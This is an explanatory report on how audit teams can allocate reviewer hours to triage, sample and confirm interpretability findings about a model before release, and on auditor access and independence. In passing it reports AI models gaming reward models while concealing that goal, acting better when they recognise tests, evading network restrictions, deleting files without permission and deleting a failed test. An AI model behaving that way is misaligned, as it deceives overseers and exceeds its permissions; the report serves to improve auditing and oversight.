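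The estimate can also be too high if the pipelines describe the same mechanism in different words and nobody notices, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is. Missing 5 of the 20 matches would raise the estimated total from 60 to 80. When there are only a few serious findings, a single match can greatly change the estimate. If one pipeline finds four serious mechanisms and the other finds three, the estimated total is 6 with two matches and 12 with one.

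An item can be important even if several systems all discard it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of selecting research papers for a literature review. All four rejected the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers in full. A later run with an AI model kept 13 of them, and a second look at their abstracts showed that two should have gone forward. An audit team's random sample should therefore include findings that every system rejected.

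### Testing the audit with implanted behaviours

Researchers can measure recall directly if they know what there is to find. They train a model to have certain hidden behaviours, then give it to an audit team that doesn't know what those behaviours are. Unlike planting cases in a reviewer's queue, this tests the whole process, from generating findings to confirming them.

The team should record the stage at which it misses each implanted behaviour. Suppose researchers implant 20 behaviours. The pipeline generates a relevant finding for 14, ranks 9 of those high enough for someone to read, and reviewers confirm 7. Recall is 35%, and better reviewing alone could raise it to 45% at most. With only 20 behaviours, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

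Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test that included human auditors. Researchers taught a model about 52 fictional flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it to hide this goal. Three of the four human teams identified the goal, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data.

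Those successes may overstate how well an audit would do on a naturally occurring problem. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and used an autoencoder's features to find training documents about the flaws. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about worrying AI behaviour worked just as well. It warns that real problems may not have a small set of documents that explains them. The features did help in a harder case, when the model added chocolate to an omelette. Searching the data for similar text found only recipes, but some of the active features were about flaws in the scoring system.

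The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. With the most successful tool, their agent found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents. The overall rate of 58% implies a rate of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. An audit team could therefore report very different recall depending on which kind of model it used.

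Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, to make them more realistic, but other differences from natural problems are harder to remove. The implanted behaviours included flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary conversations, whereas Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes. No published test appears to show that recall on implanted behaviours predicts recall on natural ones.

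Poor results are therefore easier to interpret than good ones. A pipeline that misses a behaviour found in most conversations will probably miss rarer ones too, but finding every such common behaviour shows only that it can find behaviours of that kind.

Developers could also test a pipeline on earlier versions of their own models that had natural problems. Anthropic, for example, could run a new pipeline on the version of Mythos Preview that deleted files without permission. These tests would be more realistic, but they would have their own verification bias because they can only use problems that somebody has already found.

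### Mechanisms that never became findings

A random sample can include only findings the pipeline produced. Anthropic's autoencoder had no feature for awareness of a grader, so reviewers could have read every feature without discovering that mechanism.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when they use search terms to reduce a collection before software ranks it. ACEDS gives an example in which the search terms keep 50% of the relevant documents and the software finds 70% of those, so overall recall is 35%. An elusion test that samples only what the software discarded would miss the larger loss, which is the half of the relevant documents that the search terms removed.

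An audit report should give separate estimates for the real findings nobody read and the mechanisms the pipeline failed to find. The team can make the first estimate by reviewing a random sample of the unread findings. For the second, it has to rely on implanted behaviours, other pipelines and problems people discovered in other ways.

When staff notice a new problem during ordinary use, the team can search the pipeline's full list for a matching finding. If there is a match but it ranked 6,000th, the team needs a better ranking or more review time. If there is no match, more review time would not have helped, and the team needs a different way of searching the model.

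## What would a review process built on this evidence look like?

Suppose five reviewers have two weeks, or 400 hours in total, to audit a model before its release, and a pipeline has produced 10,000 candidates. Software has to remove most of these, and the reviewers need time to check what it removed. The table shows one way to divide the work. Engineers run the first two steps before the reviewers start.

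| Step | Amount | Hours | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | 10,000 candidates become 1,000 clusters | 0 | Anthropic and Cloudflare both do this | Observed in practice |
| Run causal tests | 300 clusters pass | 0 | Working demonstrations shorten review in software security | Observed in practice |
| First looks | 300 at 15 minutes | 75 | The earlier two-stage calculation | Inferred |
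| Full reviews | 60 at 4 hours | 240 | The MASAI trial gave riskier scans an extra reader | Tested in trials |
| Random sample of rejected candidates | 200 at 15 minutes | 50 | Lawyers and the US tax agency rely on such samples | Observed in practice |
| Planted cases | 60 at 15 minutes | 15 | Students found more rare targets in experiments | Tested in trials |
| Reserve for urgent late findings | Up to 5 full reviews | 20 | The late report in the Manchester case | Inferred |

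A method counts as tested if an experiment compared it with an alternative, and as observed if organisations use it but no experiment has made that comparison. The tests took place in breast screening and in laboratory tasks where people searched for letters. Nobody appears to have tested the whole process on interpretability findings.

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 clusters are real and important, and the causal tests pass 25 of them along with 275 false ones. If first looks then pass 90% of the real clusters and 12% of the false ones, about 55 will go to full review. If reviewers then recognise 80% of the real ones, they will confirm 18. Spending all 400 hours on full reviews of randomly chosen clusters would confirm two or three. These rates are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own.

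The causal tests in this example are lenient, since they pass 28% of the false clusters. Stricter tests would save review hours but could reject many real findings. A cluster that might involve a catastrophic risk should get a first look even if it fails the tests.

The planted cases help measure how well reviewers recognise real findings. Adding 60 of them to 500 ordinary items raises the share of real findings in the queue from about 5% to 15%. If reviewers recognise 48 of the 60, their true recognition rate is probably between 68% and 89%. The cases should cover many kinds of problem, because practice with one kind may not help with others.

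### Checking what the process removed

Candidates leave the queue at three points, and the random sample has to include candidates from each. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the number of real findings that remain if the sample contains none.

| Reason for leaving the queue | Candidates | Sampled | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into a cluster | 9,000 | 60 | About 440 |
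| Failed the causal tests | 700 | 100 | 19 |
| Rejected at first look | 245 | 40 | 16 |

For merged candidates, "real" means a separate mechanism that the software wrongly treated as a duplicate. The limit of 440 is so high that merging is the least certain step in the audit. Engineers can reduce the risk of wrong merges without using reviewers' time by testing the most typical member of each cluster and the member least like it. If the results differ, the software should split the cluster.

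A 15-minute look can't confirm a finding, so anything suspicious in the sample needs more work. If reviewers pass 12% of the 200 by mistake, a second person can look at those 24 in 6 hours. About three will remain if the two people make independent mistakes, and full reviews of these take another 12 hours. The 55 full reviews from the main queue use 220 of the 240 hours, leaving 20 for these 18 hours of follow-up. When the team calculates the limits, it should count any unresolved candidate as real. The limits also rise if reviewers miss things. If they catch only 80%, for example, the limit of 19 becomes 24.

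### When the split should change

The next table adjusts the plan for three situations.

| Activity | Standard | Very low precision | One finding could block release | Half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First looks | 75 | 75 | 75 | 35 |
| Full reviews | 240 | 180 | 160 | 120 |
| Random sample | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Planted cases | 15 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Reserve | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Repairing the pipeline | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
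| The blocking finding | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Total hours | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Suppose only 3 of the 300 clusters are real. About 38 will still pass the first look, and reviewers will spend around 150 hours to confirm two. The team can notice this early by starting full reviews before finishing the first looks. If the first 15 randomly chosen full reviews confirm nothing, probably fewer than 18% of the findings that pass are real, compared with about 40% in the standard example. The team should then look for the features or pipeline steps behind most of the false leads, as the Mayo Clinic did with its alerts. It should also double the number of planted cases, because reviewers will otherwise see almost nothing real.

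A finding that could block the release deserves far more than four hours. Two reviewers could each spend 30 hours on it separately, then spend a combined 20 hours on an experiment that both agree would settle any disagreement. Those 80 hours would cover 20 other full reviews, so spending them this way makes sense only while the answer could still change the decision.

If the team has only half the time, it should stop after about 140 first looks, which will produce about 26 full reviews. The other 160 clusters passed the causal tests but go unread, so the team has to include them in the pool it samples at random. If a sample of 100 contains no real findings, the upper limit on the share of real findings in the pool is about 3%, compared with 1.5% for a sample of 200, so the team has to make a weaker claim in the audit report.

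### What reviewers see, and when

Each first look follows the same order:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence. For a feature, this includes passages with strong and weak activity, similar passages where the feature is inactive, and the causal test beside its random comparison. The software hides the automated label, the priority score and other people's verdicts.
2. The reviewer writes a description, the most serious plausible explanation and an innocent one, and estimates how likely the serious one is.
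3. The software saves these notes and reveals the label. The reviewer can then revise the notes, and the software keeps both versions.
4. The reviewer passes or rejects the finding, gives a specific reason and records what new evidence would change the decision.

The earlier feature was active when a coding model deleted a failed test. A reviewer who first sees that it is also active during routine deletions might write "deleting any file" and estimate a 20% chance that it represents concealment. The reviewer then has a reason to doubt the label "hiding evidence" when it appears. The best evidence for withholding labels comes from AI checkers, so the benefit for human reviewers is an inference. Reviewers also need an explicit instruction to pass doubtful findings on.

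In a full review, the reviewer fills in a table of rival explanations, with a row for the base rate, and writes down what each explanation predicts before running a new experiment. Barez's related proposal is that people should see the predicted side effects of a model change before making it.

Three of the four hours can go to the main reviewer and one to a second person, who works from the same evidence without seeing the main reviewer's conclusion. For findings that depend heavily on the estimated harm, the second person should know what tools and permissions the released model will have. If the two disagree, whoever gave the higher estimate explains the evidence for it before anyone averages the estimates.

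### Escalating, reopening and stopping

A reviewer who suspects a serious problem should tell the audit lead in writing the same day, and a full review should start within one working day. The Manchester case supports a short limit, but no experiment shows that one day is the right limit. The reserve covers five such reviews. On the ninth of the ten working days, the team can use any hours it no longer needs for emergencies to review the highest-scoring unread findings.

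The team reopens a rejected finding if:

- the new evidence that the reviewer described appears
- another pipeline, or someone using the model, finds what looks like the same mechanism
- a second reader shows that reviewers have been rejecting similar findings by mistake
- the team changes the threshold that excluded it
- the developer gives the model new tools or permissions that would make the mechanism more dangerous.

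If the audit used an early version of the model, engineers should repeat the causal tests of confirmed findings on the version the company plans to release.

Review ends when the hours run out or when no remaining finding could change the release decision. The team should not keep drawing random samples until one looks good. If a serious finding is still unresolved at the deadline, the team should report it as unresolved, with the current estimate of its probability. The person responsible for the release then has to decide whether to wait.

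### What the audit report should disclose

A reader can judge the audit only if the report includes:

- the number of candidates generated, merged, rejected by tests, read and confirmed
- the hours spent on each step and the typical length of a first look
- the results of the random sample and the upper limit for each group
- the number of planted cases and how many the reviewers recognised
- every change to a threshold, with its date, reason and effect
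- a separate estimate of what the pipeline failed to find, based on models with implanted behaviours
- any serious findings that remain unresolved
- who did the reviewing, who paid them, and what access they requested and did not get.

Developers have often left out this kind of context. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described the evaluation process, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. The scores measure disclosure, so a report could get full marks by explaining that an audit was poor and why.

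Government guidance already recommends some of these disclosures for other tests. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, developed *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators who refine a test to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Both recommendations would suit an interpretability pipeline whose thresholds change during an audit.

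### Who should do the reviewing

A developer's own staff know the model and can start work immediately, but their employer usually wants to release it. Outside auditors are freer to report problems, provided they can get enough access to find them.

Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The published commitments also don't specify what an auditor must examine, so a company could meet the deadline with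 an auditor who never sees an interpretability finding.

In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements to embed outside assessors within the company, which give some idea of what such work may involve. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, a non-profit research lab:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many transcripts from training and testing.
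- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.
- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, and Transluce can take unresolved concerns to it directly.

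The direct route to the committee is useful because it lets reviewers escalate serious findings to people outside the team that built the model. The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits a pre-release audit, because such an audit always examines a model that the public can't use yet.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the assignment closest to the process described here. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Two other assessors are also involved. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo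 Research is sending six people for four months. If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, or ten times the budget in the example.

Researchers have criticised these arrangements as too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees can reveal blind spots. The Manchester inquiry similarly learned more by questioning the officers who had handled the intelligence. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

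Government evaluators may be able to demand access instead of negotiating it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission obtain a model's weights, inspect the state of the system and receive any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Interpretability work needs this kind of access because using a model through an ordinary interface doesn't expose its internal activity. Governments can have conflicts of interest too, for instance if they buy the model or want a national company to succeed.

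### What standards exist for outside audits

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independent evaluators with editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. The forum has also published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for disclosing the conditions of an evaluation. Transluce plans to use the standard in its report on OpenAI.

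*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has gaps. It covers evaluators' employment by the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent employment or job offers. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was marked "No" while an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, though the assessment disclosed the discussions elsewhere. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in their organisation, but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling it. This could matter for Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

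The International Network's guidance covers testing methods in more detail, but mainly for automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how a model tends to behave. No published standard appears to specify how auditors should choose among thousands of interpretability findings, how many rejected findings they should sample, or how quickly they must escalate a serious one.

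Until one exists, a company and its auditor could divide the work so that neither checks its own work. The company's staff could do most of the first looks, while the auditor chooses the planted cases, draws the random sample, reads the findings that staff rejected and gives second opinions on serious ones. The sample and the planted cases alone take 65 hours of the 400-hour plan, although staff would still have to judge the planted cases. A government evaluator could repeat the most important causal tests. This arrangement is an inference from the Irish document review, where the original reviewers usually overestimated their recall when they checked the unread documents themselves.

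How to pay auditors is a separate problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money in a common fund. Auditors' income would then depend less on the companies they assess, provided those companies don't also control which auditors the fund supports.

### Would behavioural tests be a better use of the time?

A critic could argue, with good evidence, that the team should spend its 400 hours testing what the model does. In AuditBench, the most successful tools prompted the model instead of examining its internals. Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours when its staff used the model. A behavioural transcript is also easier to judge, because the reader doesn't have to work out what a feature means.

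A model can behave well because it recognises a test, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved worse on some tests when researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognised them. Most audits should probably spend more time on behaviour than on the model's internals, but some internal review is worthwhile if it covers what behavioural tests can't.

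A team can use its own results to adjust how it divides hours between internal review and behavioural testing. Suppose reviewers confirm 18 findings in the 400 hours of internal review, and behavioural tests had already revealed 14 of them. That is 100 hours for each new problem. If behavioural testing finds a new one every 50 hours, the team should move some hours there in the next audit, but not all, because returns usually fall as testing continues. One severe problem can also justify more hours than several minor ones.

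### Leaving room for the unexpected

Another objection is that fixed rules would stop an expert from following up on a strange finding. A rule that required transcripts to match a probe's concept would have discarded the copied solution that Anthropic's boredom probe found. In the Manchester case, the officers who saw the intelligence suspected a link to terrorism that no automated process had identified.

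Reviewers could use up to six of the 60 full reviews on findings they choose themselves, including ones that failed a causal test. These would replace the lowest-scoring findings, which the report would list as unread. Before starting each of these reviews, the reviewer would write a sentence saying what seems odd and what result would show that the suspicion was wrong.

The team could then compare how often the experts' choices and the findings selected by the rule turn out to be real and serious. Six reviews from one audit are too few to show whether the experts' choices are better than selection by score, but ten audits would provide 60. If the experts' choices are better, the team can spend more of the review hours on them and use the experts' written reasons to improve the score.
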